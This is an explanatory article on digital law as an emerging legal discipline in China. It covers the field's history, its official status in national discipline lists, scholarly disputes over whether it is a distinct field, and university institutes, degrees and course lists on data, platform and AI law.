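# Digital law as a new legal discipline in China, and how it teaches AI

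## What digital law is and how China recognises a discipline

Digital law (数字法学, sometimes translated "digital jurisprudence") is a field of legal scholarship in China that covers the legal questions raised by data, algorithms, online platforms and artificial intelligence. It also covers the use of digital tools in legal work, such as software that finds similar past cases for a judge. Research in the field began growing quickly around 2017. In February 2023 the Party and state leadership put digital law on a short list of emerging legal disciplines to develop faster. Sun (2026) ranks it among the fastest-growing legal disciplines of recent years in *法學學術期刊如何回應數字法學*, an article on how law journals should respond to the field. Sun also reports that critics find some of the work anti-intellectual or imaginary.

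Scholars use the word "discipline" (学科) loosely for any body of research with its own questions. The Chinese state uses it for a coded entry in a list that governs which degrees a university may award. Digital law is clearly a discipline in the loose sense, but its official status is harder to establish because China keeps several lists that differ.

### The field and its neighbours

Digital law covers data, platforms and AI, according to Peking University Law School's (2025) introduction to a specialism for its professional master's students. Lists of its topics usually include algorithms too. Some of the research treats these as things for the law to govern. Its questions include who may sell a dataset, what a platform owes its users, and who pays when a self-driving car hits someone. Other research uses digital technology as an instrument, for example to analyse large numbers of judgments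 statistically. In *中国数字法学研究的奠基与深拓*, a survey of Chinese work from 2018 to 2023, Song and Zhao (2024) credit this distinction between object and instrument to the legal scholar Hu Ming.

Four other names circulate for overlapping ground:

- Computational law (计算法学), as scholars at Tsinghua University propose it, is the study of law through computational thinking, data analysis and legal technology, so it starts from a method where digital law usually starts from a subject matter.
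- Data law (数据法学) is narrower than digital law and deals with rights in data, trade in data, and its protection and security.
- AI law (人工智能法学) deals with AI systems alone: liability for the harm they do, rights in what they generate, and rules for the people who build and use them.
- Digital rule of law (数字法治) is the practice that digital law studies, namely governing digital society by law and using digital technology in courts and government.

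Scholars have openly debated which name to use. Shen Weixing of Tsinghua wrote an essay on the question "why computational law?" in Wang, Shen and Long (2022), *“新时代复合型法治人才的培养”大家谈*, a collection by law school deans. "Digital rule of law" has the strongest political backing of the five terms. Zhou (2023), in *习近平法治思想的数字法治观*, derives its scope from Xi Jinping's statements on the digital economy, digital government, social governance and the international order of the internet. In everyday academic use, the terms overlap. Song and Zhao count AI law and computational law as part of digital law research, which makes digital law the umbrella term, and at least one university has named a degree specialty after the practice instead of the field.

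### Three periods

Song and Zhao divide the history of the research into three periods, and a state project stands behind each of them.

The first began with China's fifth round of judicial reform and centred on smart courts, which serve documents, keep case files and resolve disputes online, and use software to assist the judge. Scholars mainly asked whether a machine could make a judicial decision at all, and within what limits. Most came to accept that the technology made judging faster and more accurate, and the debate shifted to how much courts should let it do.

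In the second period, the drafting of the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law made privacy, platforms and algorithms the main topics across the established branches of law. Civil lawyers asked whether users' consent to data collection means much when they face a giant platform, and whether people have a right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision. Criminal lawyers worked on online fraud and the offence of infringing personal information. Administrative lawyers said that large platforms held a kind of private power, and argued that public regulation had to fill the gaps that private law left.

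The third period began in 2019, when the leadership, at a Party plenum, first listed data as a factor of production that can earn a share of income, as labour and capital do. This made the previously abstract question of who owns data urgent. Scholars have proposed treating data as ordinary property, a new type of property or intellectual property, or creating a separate data right. They went on to study data trading, cross-border transfers and corporate compliance and then, after the release of ChatGPT, the regulation of generative AI.

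These periods overlap. The third begins with the 2019 plenum, before the legislature had passed the Civil Code (2020) or the Personal Information Protection Law (2021), which belong to the second. The periods are probably better understood as layers, since scholars kept writing about smart courts after data ownership became a popular topic. The sequence helps explain the field's unusual makeup, because each new state project brought in specialists from another branch of law, many of whom kept using that branch's concepts. Scholars still disagree about whether the result is one coherent field.

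### How a field becomes official

A new field can enter the Chinese system at several levels, and different bodies control them.

1. The first-level discipline is the broadest unit of graduate education. The State Council Academic Degrees Committee, which oversees degrees nationwide, issues the list of these together with the Ministry of Education. Their list of September 2022, the *研究生教育学科专业目录* (2022), contains broad categories, first-level disciplines and professional degrees, and nothing finer. Law has the code 0301. The authorities use this list when they decide which universities may award master's degrees and doctorates in a subject.

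2. Second-level disciplines are the specialties inside a first-level discipline, such as criminal law. Since the 2022 list has none, universities go on using names and codes from an older national list. The *学科分类参考目录* (2024), a reference list that its compilers drew from the ministry's catalogue, gives ten for law, running from 030101 (legal theory) to 030110 (military law).

3. A university may also set up a specialty itself, under rules that the Academic Degrees Committee lays down. A letter in the fifth place of the code gives such a specialty away. Z stands for a self-set specialty within one first-level discipline, and J for a cross-disciplinary one. The digit after the letter is only a serial number.

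4. Undergraduate majors have a list of their own, which the Ministry of Education publishes and has updated every year since 2024. According to the explanatory notes in the ministry's *普通高等学校本科专业目录* (2025), the suffix T marks a major that meets a special economic or social need, and K marks one where the state controls which universities may offer it. Law is a K major: Lanzhou University Law School gives its code as 030101K. The same six digits without the K mean legal theory on the graduate side, which is an easy way to misread a Chinese prospectus.

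The few universities with the power to review their own degree authorisations have another route. They can create a cross-disciplinary field and run it at first level. The field's code begins with 99, and its name comes from the Academic Degrees Committee's approval document. Fudan University in Shanghai has run anthropology this way since September 2024.

Guangdong University of Finance and Economics provides an example of the third route for digital law. Its law school offers an academic master's specialty called "digital rule of law", with the code 0301J2. The university's prospectus page, *数字法治*, describes the specialty as cross-disciplinary. In the code, 0301 stands for law, J for cross-disciplinary, and 2 for the second in the series. AI law is one of the specialty's three research directions. The university's 2024 report on the law degree lists digital rule of law among eight second-level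 specialties. It gives the year each of the other seven was authorised, between 2003 and 2011, but no authorisation year for digital rule of law.

A student can earn a master's degree in this specialty, and its code is genuine, but the code is evidence of one university's decision, not a national one. The university can also reconsider that decision. The same report acknowledges that having eight directions has spread the law school's research thin, and it proposes consolidating them, though AI law is among the areas it would favour.

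Fudan makes a useful comparison because its catalogue is recent and marks every self-set specialty. The version that Fudan University (2026) compiled in July 2026 lists nine numbered law specialties, 030101 to 030109, which are the ten on the older national list minus military law. It also lists two self-set cross-disciplinary specialties, one in discipline inspection (the Party's internal anti-corruption work) and one in global governance. Digital law is absent, although Fudan had the power to create it as a specialty and set up two similar ones in June 2026, "digital public governance" under public administration and "financial technology" under applied economics. This is only one university, so it proves little about the country as a whole.

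### The 2023 Opinions

The strongest official support for digital law is a policy document, the *Opinions on Strengthening Legal Education and Legal Theory Research in the New Era*, which the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and of the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in February 2023. Zhengzhou Daily (2023) printed the text on 27 February. The document mentions digital law once, in point nine, and does not define it.

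Point nine groups the legal disciplines and uses a different verb for each group. It calls for renewing the content of legal theory, legal history and the established specialties, from constitutional to military law. Universities should "strengthen" legislation studies, cultural law, education law, national security law and interregional law. They should "accelerate the development" of five emerging disciplines: social governance law, science and technology law, digital law, climate law and maritime law. A separate sentence covers the study of discipline inspection and of internal Party regulations. Point nine then calls for law to merge with other subjects, including network engineering.

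The drafters were more specific about international law than about digital law. Universities that review their own authorisations may set up a first-level discipline or a professional master's degree related to international law, and universities with doctoral authorisation in law may set up second-level disciplines. For digital law, the drafters named no level, code, responsible body or deadline of its own. Song and Zhao likewise read the text as settling that digital law is an emerging discipline but leaving open how it relates to law as a first-level discipline. They add that most researchers cautiously hold that digital law has some of the qualities of an independent discipline but still belongs under law.

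The two offices asked in point nine for a new mechanism that combines disciplines universities set up themselves with disciplines the authorities steer them towards. On that reading, a specialty like Guangdong's is what the policy calls for, and the lack of a national code is not a sign of neglect. The wording leaves unclear who should do the steering. Wang Jian, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, pointed out in the university's *两办《意见》大家谈* (2023) that the Opinions give the justice authorities a part in guiding legal education, although that task has been missing from their official functions since a reform in 2000.

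Commentary on the Opinions has not filled the gap. In *A Programmatic Document for Strengthening Legal Education and Legal Theory Research*, Zhang Wenxian (2024), a legal theorist at Jilin University, calls the Opinions a milestone in legal education since 1949. His summary covers Party leadership, guiding principles, goals and management systems, but singles out none of the emerging disciplines. The likely reason is that digital law was a small item in a document about who runs legal education and for what purpose. Hostility is unlikely, since Zhang defended the idea of "digital human rights" in the press in 2019.

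### What the current lists contain

China's September 2022 list of graduate disciplines has no first-level discipline or professional degree in digital law or AI law within its law category. No later edition is confirmed, and Fudan's catalogue of July 2026 still follows the 2022 codes.

The Academic Degrees Committee's *研究生教育学科专业简介及其学位基本要求* (2024), the official description of graduate disciplines, is more informative. The committee's expert panels completed it in January 2024, eleven months after the Opinions. Its entry for law describes nineteen fields, far more than the ten with old code numbers. They include health law and the study of internal Party regulations, but not digital law or any of the other four emerging disciplines that universities were told to speed up in the Opinions.

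The closest match to digital law is "network and information law". The panels class it with the branches of law, and it covers personal information, electronic evidence, online commerce and information security. The description doesn't include algorithms, platforms or AI, so the field only partly matches the digital law of Song and Zhao's second period and has little of the third. The last of the nineteen, "cross-disciplinary law", is a catch-all for new fields in which lawyers study another domain or borrow another discipline's methods, so it could include digital law along with many other subjects.

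The evidence is thinner for undergraduate majors. The ministry has issued a list for each year from 2024 to 2026. The 2025 list is dated April 2025, but the exact date of the 2024 list is unconfirmed. Zou (2026), in *38 new majors added in cutting-edge fields*, reported that the ministry announced the 2026 additions on 28 April, and Chen (2026), in *大学专业调整不是简单的“加减法”*, puts the new total at 883 majors. Zou and Chen highlight additions such as embodied intelligence, agricultural robotics, brain-computer science and deep-earth engineering. None of the additions they highlight is a law major, but the others may include one. It is also unconfirmed whether digital law or AI law appears in the law section of any of the three lists.

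Economics shows that a field with "digital" in its name can gain full entry to the lists. Digital economy has been an undergraduate major since 2018, with the code 020109T in the ministry's 2024 list. It became a professional master's degree in the 2022 graduate list, under 0258, and the 2024 description includes digital economics among the fourteen second-level disciplines of applied economics.

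## The dispute over whether digital law is a distinct field

The 2023 Opinions call digital law a discipline without giving reasons, and scholars still argue about what it is. Sun lists four answers in the Chinese literature: a discipline, a theory, a domain, and a paradigm (a shared set of concepts and methods through which researchers see their problems). The accounts differ mainly in how much of existing legal thought they would replace.

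Song and Zhao distinguish three stages by how deeply digital technology shapes legal scholarship. At the first, lawyers use the technology as a tool. At the second, they study and regulate it. At the third, digital law becomes the foundation of legal thought and replaces what Chinese authors call "modern law" (现代法学), the existing body of scholarship with its division into branches. These stages don't match the three historical periods that Song and Zhao also describe. They think most research is at the first two stages and may stay there for a long time, but they still consider the third worth pursuing.

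### From a tool to a new foundation

Hu Ming's distinction between object and tool requires the least change to existing law, and scholars can accept it without giving up a theory. Song and Zhao report that Hu's 2022 article pairs the distinction with two main methods, one built around legal norms and the other driven by data modelling. The account still needs a reason to keep object and tool in one field, because a scholar who works out liability for self-driving cars and one who runs statistics on thousands of judgments may have little to discuss. The best reason is probably that some questions need both. For example, deciding how far a judge may rely on software that recommends sentences requires knowing sentencing law and how the software produces its recommendations.

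Peng Chengxin, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, treats digital law as domain law (领域法学), an approach that groups legal questions by area of social life and draws on several branches of law. In *Digital Jurisprudence* (2024), Peng observes that digital disputes involve composite objects, many kinds of parties and several kinds of legal relationship. A single dataset may contain personal details and trade secrets, and users, a platform and a regulator may all have an interest in it. Peng wants domain law to work alongside the branches of law, and proposes to classify data rights, set tiered rules for trading data, share the governance of algorithms among several parties and coordinate remedies.

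Domain law can justify digital law as a distinct field only if domain law is itself sound. In *领域法学的理论反思与证成* (2025), He Songwei of Jilin University doubts that it is yet. Scholars have used domain law to justify digital, environmental and agricultural law, but He Songwei argues that they have generalised from those domains without justifying the approach itself. He Songwei accepts that research across branches of law is necessary, but objects to the habit of declaring a field an independent discipline before it has a research paradigm, because this creates a false prosperity.

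Ma Changshan, of East China University of Political Science and Law, makes the broadest claim. Song and Zhao summarise Ma's 2022 article as saying that digital law is an upgrade of modern law as a whole, not a supplement to it or a new branch of it. Ma had already described a "legal revolution" in theory, rules and judicial practice in *智能互联网时代的法律变革* (2018), an article on legal change in the age of the smart internet. According to the article, law's basic categories are changing. New ideas of justice appear for data, code and algorithms, and rights, duties and the relation between rights and power take new forms. People act in physical and virtual space at once, often jointly with machines, which makes causes and consequences harder to trace.

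This thesis, the most ambitious account of digital law, is hard to prove because its supporters must show that the old categories break down, not just that they need new examples. It is also the weakest argument for officially recognizing digital law as a separate specialty, since an upgrade of all law would change criminal law and civil law too and so can't be listed beside them.

The camps overlap. Song and Zhao cite both Ma's article and a 2023 article by Peng for the upgrade thesis, and Peng's later work on domain law also calls for a new research paradigm. Not all supporters of a new paradigm think that one exists yet. Mei Xiaying, of the University of International Business and Economics, argues in *The Complex Systems and Intelligence Emergence* (2024) that digital law research still relies on the old paradigm. In Mei's view, researchers misunderstand how information behaves in a digital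 system because they break systems into parts, separate subjects from objects and think linearly. Mei suggests borrowing from complexity science, which studies how order emerges from many interacting parts. This proposal is for future work, which suggests that Ma's upgrade has yet to happen.

### Computational law and the case for its name

In *A New Paradigm of Legal Research* (2020), Shen Weixing and Liu Yun of Tsinghua base computational law on the claim that information technology is essentially computation. They use "computation" broadly, to include logical reasoning and even a way of observing the world. Their field applies computational thinking to legal problems, including new ones that computing creates, and also includes data analysis and legal technology.

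Shen and Liu Yun expect this to end the fragmentation of "law plus information technology", in which each new technology gets its own literature. They also want legal researchers to analyze data as well as norms.

In his 2022 essay, Shen defends the name "computational law" chiefly by criticizing the alternatives. He argues that names taken from an object of study date quickly. Internet law was followed by data law and AI law, and blockchain law or cloud computing law could be next. Each new name also leaves out earlier subjects, since "AI law" does not obviously cover ordinary internet disputes. A name taken from a method would cover both old and future technologies. Shen adds that other sciences are already named after computing, such as computational chemistry and computational linguistics, and that the term has a history abroad. Peter Seipel wrote a doctoral thesis called *Computing Law*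 in Sweden in 1977, and Stanford University has held conferences on computational law since 2013.

Shen also thinks law suits computation. Civil law judges apply a code by deduction, like AI that reasons from explicit rules, while common law judges reason from past cases, like AI that learns patterns from examples.

The complaint about dated names works well against "data law" and "AI law". Shen also rejects "digital law", but the complaint is much weaker there, because "digital" fits all of these technologies about as well as "computational" does. Computational thinking also doesn't quite fit the subject as a method. A civil lawyer who asks whether a click on a privacy notice counts as consent is interpreting rules in the ordinary way, and calling this computational thinking stretches the term.

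Some quantitative researchers dislike the name for a different reason. In *数量关系法律现象实证研究之定位*, Qu Maohui and Zheng Jianfeng (2025) say that smart technology is an important tool for empirical legal research, but that naming the research after the tool describes it badly. They don't object to quantitative analysis of judgments, but they prefer the name "quantitative law" (数量法学) for work that starts from legal facts and studies the numerical relations among them.

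### Does the field have its own problems and theory?

Song Weizhi argues in *Has Digital Law Really Arrived?* (2024) that digital law has neither a clear problem area nor enough theory to be a distinct field. In Song's view, its questions are basically technical, and lawyers can deal with them by improving existing theory. Song also argues that digital law has not broken out of the traditional framework for thinking about power or produced a theory of how technology goes beyond that framework, and calls it "a vague summary of technology application scenarios". Because digital society is only one of many ways to look at society, Song concludes, its arrival doesn't oblige legal scholarship to become digital.

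Sun replies that even the sceptics mostly accept that a cluster of problems exists around algorithms, data and platforms, and merely relabel it as "technology settings". That seems right, since who may sell a dataset is a question of entitlement that no engineer can settle. *On the Shift of Research Paradigm in Digital Law* (2024) adds that the research has always centred on legal relationships, with technical knowledge serving as evidence. This defence supports calling the field law, but if digital law studies legal relationships as every other branch does, nobody has yet shown what makes it distinct.

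The charge about theory is harder to answer. Zheng Zhihang, of Shandong University, regards an ordered set of categories as a sign that a science is mature. In *当代中国数字法学的自主性构建* (2024), an article on building an independent Chinese digital law, Zheng proposes arranging these categories under four headings: what digital law is, what it values, how it operates and what methods it uses. Some categories would continue or extend existing ones and others would be new, but the proposal is still a plan for a theory.

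Sun admits that the theory is immature and the methods are not fully independent, but argues that the critics apply the wrong test. They demand that a new discipline have what the mature branches have in common, such as a systematic body of statute, coherent principles and a separate method. Sun calls this a chicken-and-egg fallacy, because it requires a discipline to be mature before it can be founded. If every legal discipline needed its own code, many existing ones would fail. The demand for a separate method is not much stronger, because the established branches largely share theirs.

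This answers that particular demand, but it doesn't show that digital law will mature, and supporters of almost any new label could say the same. Sun's case therefore depends on whether the theory develops.

Liu Yanhong, of Southeast University in Nanjing, had already questioned whether there was anything for such a theory to explain. *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* (2019), a critique of anti-intellectual tendencies in AI law research, argues that AI does not change the foundations of legal theory and doctrine, and challenges only the application of existing knowledge to new settings. Liu Yanhong contends that many scholars mistake questions of application for fundamental ones or invent false problems by attaching "AI" to a legal topic. One example is the wave of work on the criminal liability of AI that followed the government's 2017 plan for developing the technology. Liu Yanhong wrote before ChatGPT,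 and AI is now far more capable. This makes the cases harder but doesn't refute the argument, which is about how much legal doctrine can absorb.

Sun, a deputy editor of the Shanghai journal that printed this critique, accepts much of it. Sun considers it an exaggeration to call the impact on traditional theory "subversive". Freedom to arrange one's own affairs remains basic to civil law, and criminal law still punishes only what a statute forbids. Courts can often handle digital cases by reading words such as "space" or "property" more broadly.

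Sun does see strain in some places. Ownership of some digital assets depends on encryption and a shared ledger, with no central register. Copyright lawyers have to decide whether training generative AI counts as fair use or whether the right of reproduction needs to change. When many people and machines contribute to one harm, there may be no one to hold responsible. Governments also increasingly regulate by imposing duties on platforms, which shape their users' behaviour through code. Most of these strains arise inside a particular branch of law, so they support Liu Yanhong's view of the foundations more than Ma's. Regulation through platforms is the most likely to be something the older branches handle badly.

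Lei Lei and Sun Guanhao, whom Sun Jianwei quotes, raised a further objection in 2024. Digital law claims AI law, network law and data law as subdivisions, so its supporters must explain how it relates to them if it is to be an independent branch. Sun Jianwei responds by proposing a general part with special parts beneath it, as in criminal law, where general rules on intent or attempt apply to every offence. Sun Jianwei admits that work on the general part has barely started and that its value to the special parts is unproven. To succeed, the general part would need principles that apply to data, platforms and algorithms alike and do more than restate general principles of law.

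### Disagreements about words

Some of this dispute is about what "discipline" means. Song Weizhi denies that digital law is a genuine proposition in legal theory. Sun starts from the dictionary definition, a division of knowledge or a subject taught in schools, and looks for a set of problems, a body of knowledge, and organisations that produce and pass on that knowledge. Both can be right, because a field without a distinctive theory can still have problems, degrees and research centres.

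Sun also borrows a sentence from a 2023 article by the legal theorist Chen Jinghui on digital law and the division of branches. According to that sentence, a branch of law is marked by a social fact, namely that the members of the "legal complex", the community of people who work with law, jointly recognise it. Sun thinks digital law already has this recognition, but Chen's sentence contains only the test, not that conclusion. In *法典化與法體系的內部構成*, a work on codification, Chen argues that only a branch with a complete set of values of its own can have a code, so some branches can't have one. If that is correct, the lack of a Digital Code doesn't prove that digital law isn't a branch.

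The word "paradigm" causes similar confusion. Liu Jianhong and Yu Pin (2024), of the University of Macau, trace the term to Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who held that a new paradigm replaces the old one and that the two have no common measure. They argue that paradigms in social science gain and lose popularity but rarely disappear. Digital law could be a paradigm in this weaker sense even if civil lawyers carried on much as before. Song and Zhao's third stage would be closer to a new paradigm in Kuhn's sense, because digital law would supersede the logic and values of modern law.

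Even if scholars agreed on terminology, they would still disagree about whether problems that cross several branches of law need principles that no single branch can supply, and whether digital life requires new basic concepts. Personal information is a good test of the need for common principles, and "digital human rights" is a good test of the need for new concepts.

### Personal information

Sun treats the combination of civil, regulatory and criminal remedies as a characteristic feature of digital law. If a company sells its users' phone numbers and home addresses, for example, the users can turn to civil law, which Sun divides here into personality rights, contract and tort. The Civil Code also lets people consult, copy, correct and delete information about themselves. Regulators set rules for collecting and using the information and punish companies that break them. In serious cases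 prosecutors can bring charges for infringing citizens' personal information, and refusing to carry out network security duties is a separate offence.

Combining civil, administrative and criminal law doesn't by itself require a new discipline. A drunk driver who injures someone can also face a civil claim, an administrative penalty and a prosecution, but drunk-driving law isn't a separate discipline. Environmental law combines the same branches and does have its own place on the older national list. Legislators can also bring the branches together themselves. *From Departmental Legislation to Domain Legislation* (2024) describes how they start from a major risk in one area of life and coordinate the tools of different branches around it, which avoids the fragmentation and gaps that come from legislating branch by branch.

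A stronger argument for a separate field would be that the branches share a question none of them can answer alone. In Song and Zhao's survey, civil lawyers debate consent, criminal lawyers ask what interest the offence protects, and some administrative lawyers begin from the state's duty to protect personal information. In *数字时代的身份构建及其法律保障*, an article that followed the passage of the Personal Information Protection Law, Lu Qing writes that scholars disagree most deeply about why personal information needs protection at all.

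Lu answers that the law protects a person's freedom to build an identity across different social relationships, and the integrity of that identity. Existing rights to one's name, likeness, reputation and privacy don't fully cover this, because the new protection extends to an identity the person is still forming. If regulators and criminal courts accepted this answer, it could guide all three branches. Yet Lu reaches it through the history of personality rights, which civil lawyers already study. Personal information is therefore a good reason for specialists to work together but a weaker reason for a separate discipline, since a scholar who started from an established body of law framed the question they share.

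### Digital human rights

Human rights scholars often speak of three generations of rights: civil and political liberties, then economic and social rights, then collective rights such as the right to development. In 2019 Ma Changshan proposed a fourth generation for the digital age. Southeast University's 2021 review of the debate describes the argument for this fourth generation, which is that the information revolution has changed both the logic and the core values of human rights. The review also describes an older view, dating from at least 2008, that rights online are the same rights in a new setting.

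Ma later connected the idea to citizenship in *数字公民的身份确认及权利保障* (2023), which describes the "digital citizen" as the digital expression of a natural person. Platforms marginalize these citizens, and algorithms make decisions without involving them. Ma's remedies include legal recognition of digital citizenship and more democratic ways of governing digital life.

Liu Zhiqiang (2021), in *论“数字人权”不构成第四代人权*, rejects the concept with three arguments:

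1. Even if digital human rights exist, they fit within the three existing generations. New rights over personal data add to the list without changing its structure.
2. They lack a moral foundation. Supporters appeal to a "digital humanity", but this can't do the work that human nature does in justifying a human right.
3. They lack a constitutional foundation. The constitution doesn't provide for them, and they fail the tests of human dignity and basic necessity that an unlisted fundamental right would have to meet.

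*A Further Study of the Deconstruction and Inquiry of "Digital Human Rights"* takes the moral argument further and argues that it must be settled first, because a right that doesn't derive from the original attributes of human beings is not a human right, whatever its generation. Liu Zhiqiang accepts that individuals have rights over their data, which the Civil Code already grants, but disagrees with Ma about what kind of rights these are.

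To show that the concept of digital human rights adds something, its supporters need to identify a right that the older categories don't cover. *The Realization Path and Justification of Digital Human Rights* (2024) offers several candidates, including rights to internet access, to disconnect, to be forgotten and to a digital environment. The right to be forgotten looks like an extension of the existing right to have information deleted. A right to disconnect, at least for employees, resembles older limits on working time. A right to internet access is harder to fit into an older category, because it could require the state to provide a service that doesn't appear in earlier declarations of rights.

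Opponents can still treat access as a modern social right. *The Debate on "Digital Human Rights" in the Digital Age* (2024) argues that liberties, political participation and social rights already form a system that can protect the weak during industrial change. It also argues that the three-generation scheme hides this, which would make the argument over a fourth generation a mistake from the start.

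Wu Dezhi, of Wuhan University, finds a use for the concept of digital human rights without claiming that they form a new generation of rights. *Rethinking Digital Human Rights* (2024) argues that digital technology has strengthened the structure of industrial society without fundamentally changing it. Economic, political and other systems can use the technology to reach further into people's lives and into one another, and digital human rights limit that expansion. For Wu, internet access supports everyone's inclusion in all of these systems. This makes the concept useful for organising protections, but Ma's claim of a fourth generation requires at least one right that lawmakers could not base on an older one. Internet access comes closest, but the case for it is not yet convincing.

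## Institutes, degrees, textbooks and what students learn about AI

Chinese universities already teach digital law, though scholars have not agreed on what it is. They teach it under several names and in forms ranging from an eight-hour module to a separate school. A university can add a course or track to an existing degree without any change to the national discipline lists, so it can teach digital law well before the field is officially recognized.

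### Institutes and schools

Tsinghua University started early, approving an Institute for Studies on Artificial Intelligence and Law in December 2018. It launched the institute at an event that Tsinghua University School of Law's *2018 Computational Law Forum in Tsinghua Law School* (2018) calls the first computational law forum in mainland China. The law school runs the institute with the computer science department and the schools of software and social science, a mix that suits a field Tsinghua's scholars define by its method. Tsinghua also has a master's programme in computational law, and Southwest University of Political Science and Law in Chongqing has a school of AI law. The opening dates of both are unconfirmed.

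Peking University opened its Center for Digital Law on 8 June 2024, sixteen months after the 2023 Opinions. Its director, the administrative lawyer Wang Xixin, named four areas of work: enrolment and teaching, academic exchange, institutional research, and international cooperation, according to Peking University Law School's *Peking University Center for Digital Law and 2024 Peking University Digital Law* (2024). The teaching is offered as a digital law track within the existing professional master's degree in law.

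China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing runs a School of Data Law, which is also a research institute. The school's founding date is unconfirmed. Shi Jianzhong heads both the school and a data law laboratory that belongs to a Ministry of Education scheme. The laboratory studies law and builds software. In October 2026 it released a system for researching platforms' rules and an international version of a system for fair competition review, as Legal Daily (2026) reported in *聚中外法治智慧 绘数智治理蓝图*. The announcement includes no test results for either system.

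The newest school teaches science and technology law, a field close to digital law. The University of Science and Technology Beijing opened it on 7 November 2026 in Xiong'an, the new city south of Beijing. China Central Television (2026), in *国内首个科技法学院在雄安新区成立*, called it the first of its kind in the country. It has four units, for intellectual property, science and technology law, science and technology policy, and the foundations of law. The university plans a staff of about a hundred and wants at least half of the core teachers to have worked in industry. The school's listed subjects include AI, self-driving cars, metallurgy and critical minerals, but its first undergraduate major will combine intellectual property with engineering. The school shows that a university can easily teach AI law under a heading other than digital law.

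Sichuan University uses another heading, "smart rule of law". Its programme combines law with mathematics, statistics, computer science, Chinese literature and journalism, and aims to make the rule of law calculable. The university calls this a discipline, though it is one only in the loose sense.

### Degrees and short courses

Guangdong University of Finance and Economics offers the clearest example of a separate degree, a "digital rule of law" specialty with its own code. The university's prospectus lists nine main courses. Contract law and tort law are ordinary civil law. Information network law, e-commerce law, and network and data security deal mostly with what the law should govern. "Legal AI" and "big data and legal research methods" appear to deal with tools. The other two, "smart rule of law" and "introduction to future law", could cover either.

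The entrance examination is much more traditional, and an applicant can win a place in AI law without answering any questions about AI. Applicants to all three research directions, including AI law, sit the same papers in politics, English, legal theory with constitutional law, and the general parts of civil and criminal law. The second-round syllabus includes a few digital offences, such as infringing citizens' personal information, but only as part of ordinary criminal law.

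Nankai University in Tianjin offers a double degree in information security and law. The university recommends it to students with a strong background in science, such as winners of mathematics, physics or computing competitions. The top 45 in a written test go on to a second round, along with some provincial olympiad winners, and the university admits 30. Students take part in moot courts and study cases of computer crime. Those who find that law does not suit them can apply at the start of the second, fourth or sixth semester to continue in information security alone. Graduates can develop security products, manage networks for the government, or help write laws and technical standards.

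Beijing Institute of Technology offers a double degree in law and AI. The 2024 plan for the AI part consists of nine compulsory courses worth 26 credits, none of them about law: programming in C, data structures and algorithms, an introduction to AI, databases, machine learning, operating systems, natural language processing, big data processing, and deep learning.

The institute also offers engineers a minor in law, described in its *法学专业培养方案* (2025), the law programme for that year's entrants. The minor has 15 compulsory taught courses, from legal theory to competition law, and none is about data or AI. In both schemes, students have to work out how the two subjects fit together.

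At the small end, Shanghai Jiao Tong University has a course called "computational law" that is worth half a credit and lasts eight hours. The School of Foreign Languages runs it as an elective in a short programme on language data science. According to the syllabus, it has four two-hour units:

1. Students measure word and sentence length in legal texts and compare the complexity of translations.
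2. They collect text from the web to trace how the concept of copyright differs from related terms.
3. They use text comparison to judge whether a translation is a new version or plagiarism.
4. They analyse a collection of court rulings and judgments.

This is a sensible short course in text analysis, but it covers only part of what Shen and Liu Yun mean by computational law. It has no unit on the legal problems that computing creates.

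Figures on students are scarce. Liu Yang (2026) reported in *中国传媒大学首设人工智能治理方向法律硕士，首批计划招生10人* that Communication University of China in Beijing will admit its first master's students in AI governance law in 2027 and plans ten places. Nankai's figure of 30 also refers to planned places, not enrolled students. The number of graduates is unconfirmed for every programme described here, so nobody can yet judge them by where their graduates end up.

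### One course list in detail

Peking University Law School's course list sets out thirteen tracks in the professional master's degree. The digital law track requires 35 credits and a thesis.

| Component | Credits | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Data regulation and compliance | 3 | Compulsory |
| Platform regulation and compliance | 3 | Compulsory |
| Legal governance of AI | 3 | Compulsory |
| Frontier topics in the digital rule of law | 2 | Compulsory |
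| Legal writing and research, or legal papers and methods | 3 | Compulsory, one of two |
| Courses from a set list of 22 | 9 | Restricted electives |
| Any graduate courses in law or other departments | 4 | Free electives |
| University-wide politics and English | 5 | Compulsory |
| Internship of four to six months | 3 | Compulsory |

Students spend three compulsory credits on AI regulation, plus part of the two-credit frontier seminar, which also covers data and platforms. No compulsory course is devoted to using AI in legal work. The two-credit elective "introduction to law and AI" may cover it, though the title could equally describe a course on regulation. There are no compulsory credits in technical skills, and the closest course is a two-credit elective in empirical legal analysis. A student who takes both electives spends at most nine of the 35 credits on AI and quantitative methods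 combined, unless they use some of their free credits for a course in, say, computer science.

The other 20 restricted electives come mainly from established fields such as administrative law, patents, company law, finance and tax. This roughly fits Peng Chengxin's idea of domain law, since a lawyer who advises a platform needs several branches of law at once. In Hu Ming's terms, the track treats digital technology almost entirely as an object of law rather than a tool. That makes sense because Peking University Law School wants its graduates to work in government bodies, data exchanges, companies' legal departments and the data compliance teams of leading law firms.

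According to the school's course descriptions, the data course covers rights in data products, data trading, data transfers abroad and the technical systems that support compliance. The platform course compares Chinese regulation with that of other countries. Dai Xin and Hu Ling teach the AI course, which starts from internet law because AI's development and use rely heavily on the internet. They ask students to examine critically which legal changes the rise of AI companies really requires. Students could conclude, as Liu Yanhong does, that AI changes legal theory much less than its enthusiasts suppose.

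The digital law track also overlaps with the e-commerce law track, whose students can take all four core digital law courses as restricted electives. E-commerce law students must also take a three-credit course on personal information protection. That course is not on the digital law list, though digital law students could take it with their free credits. The omission is odd because supporters of digital law treat personal information as one of the field's central topics. Only these two tracks list the legal governance of AI, so future criminal or financial lawyers have to seek it out.

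### Where AI appears in an ordinary law degree

Most law students never choose a digital track, so the ordinary degree matters more for the profession. At Beijing Institute of Technology, law undergraduates who entered in 2025 need at least 149.5 credits to graduate. One compulsory course has AI in its title, the two-credit "AI and computing science B", which students take in the first semester.

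Beyond that, students choose 16 credits from 54 electives. The institute marks eight of these as courses that integrate AI:

- information network law
- AI in legal practice
- data law
- AI law
- personal information protection
- legal writing
- e-commerce law
- "smart justice", on technology in the courts

Each course is worth two credits. A student could fill the whole quota with them or graduate without taking any. The course on AI in legal practice splits its 32 hours equally between lectures and laboratory work, which makes it the most practical of the eight, judging by the scheduled hours.

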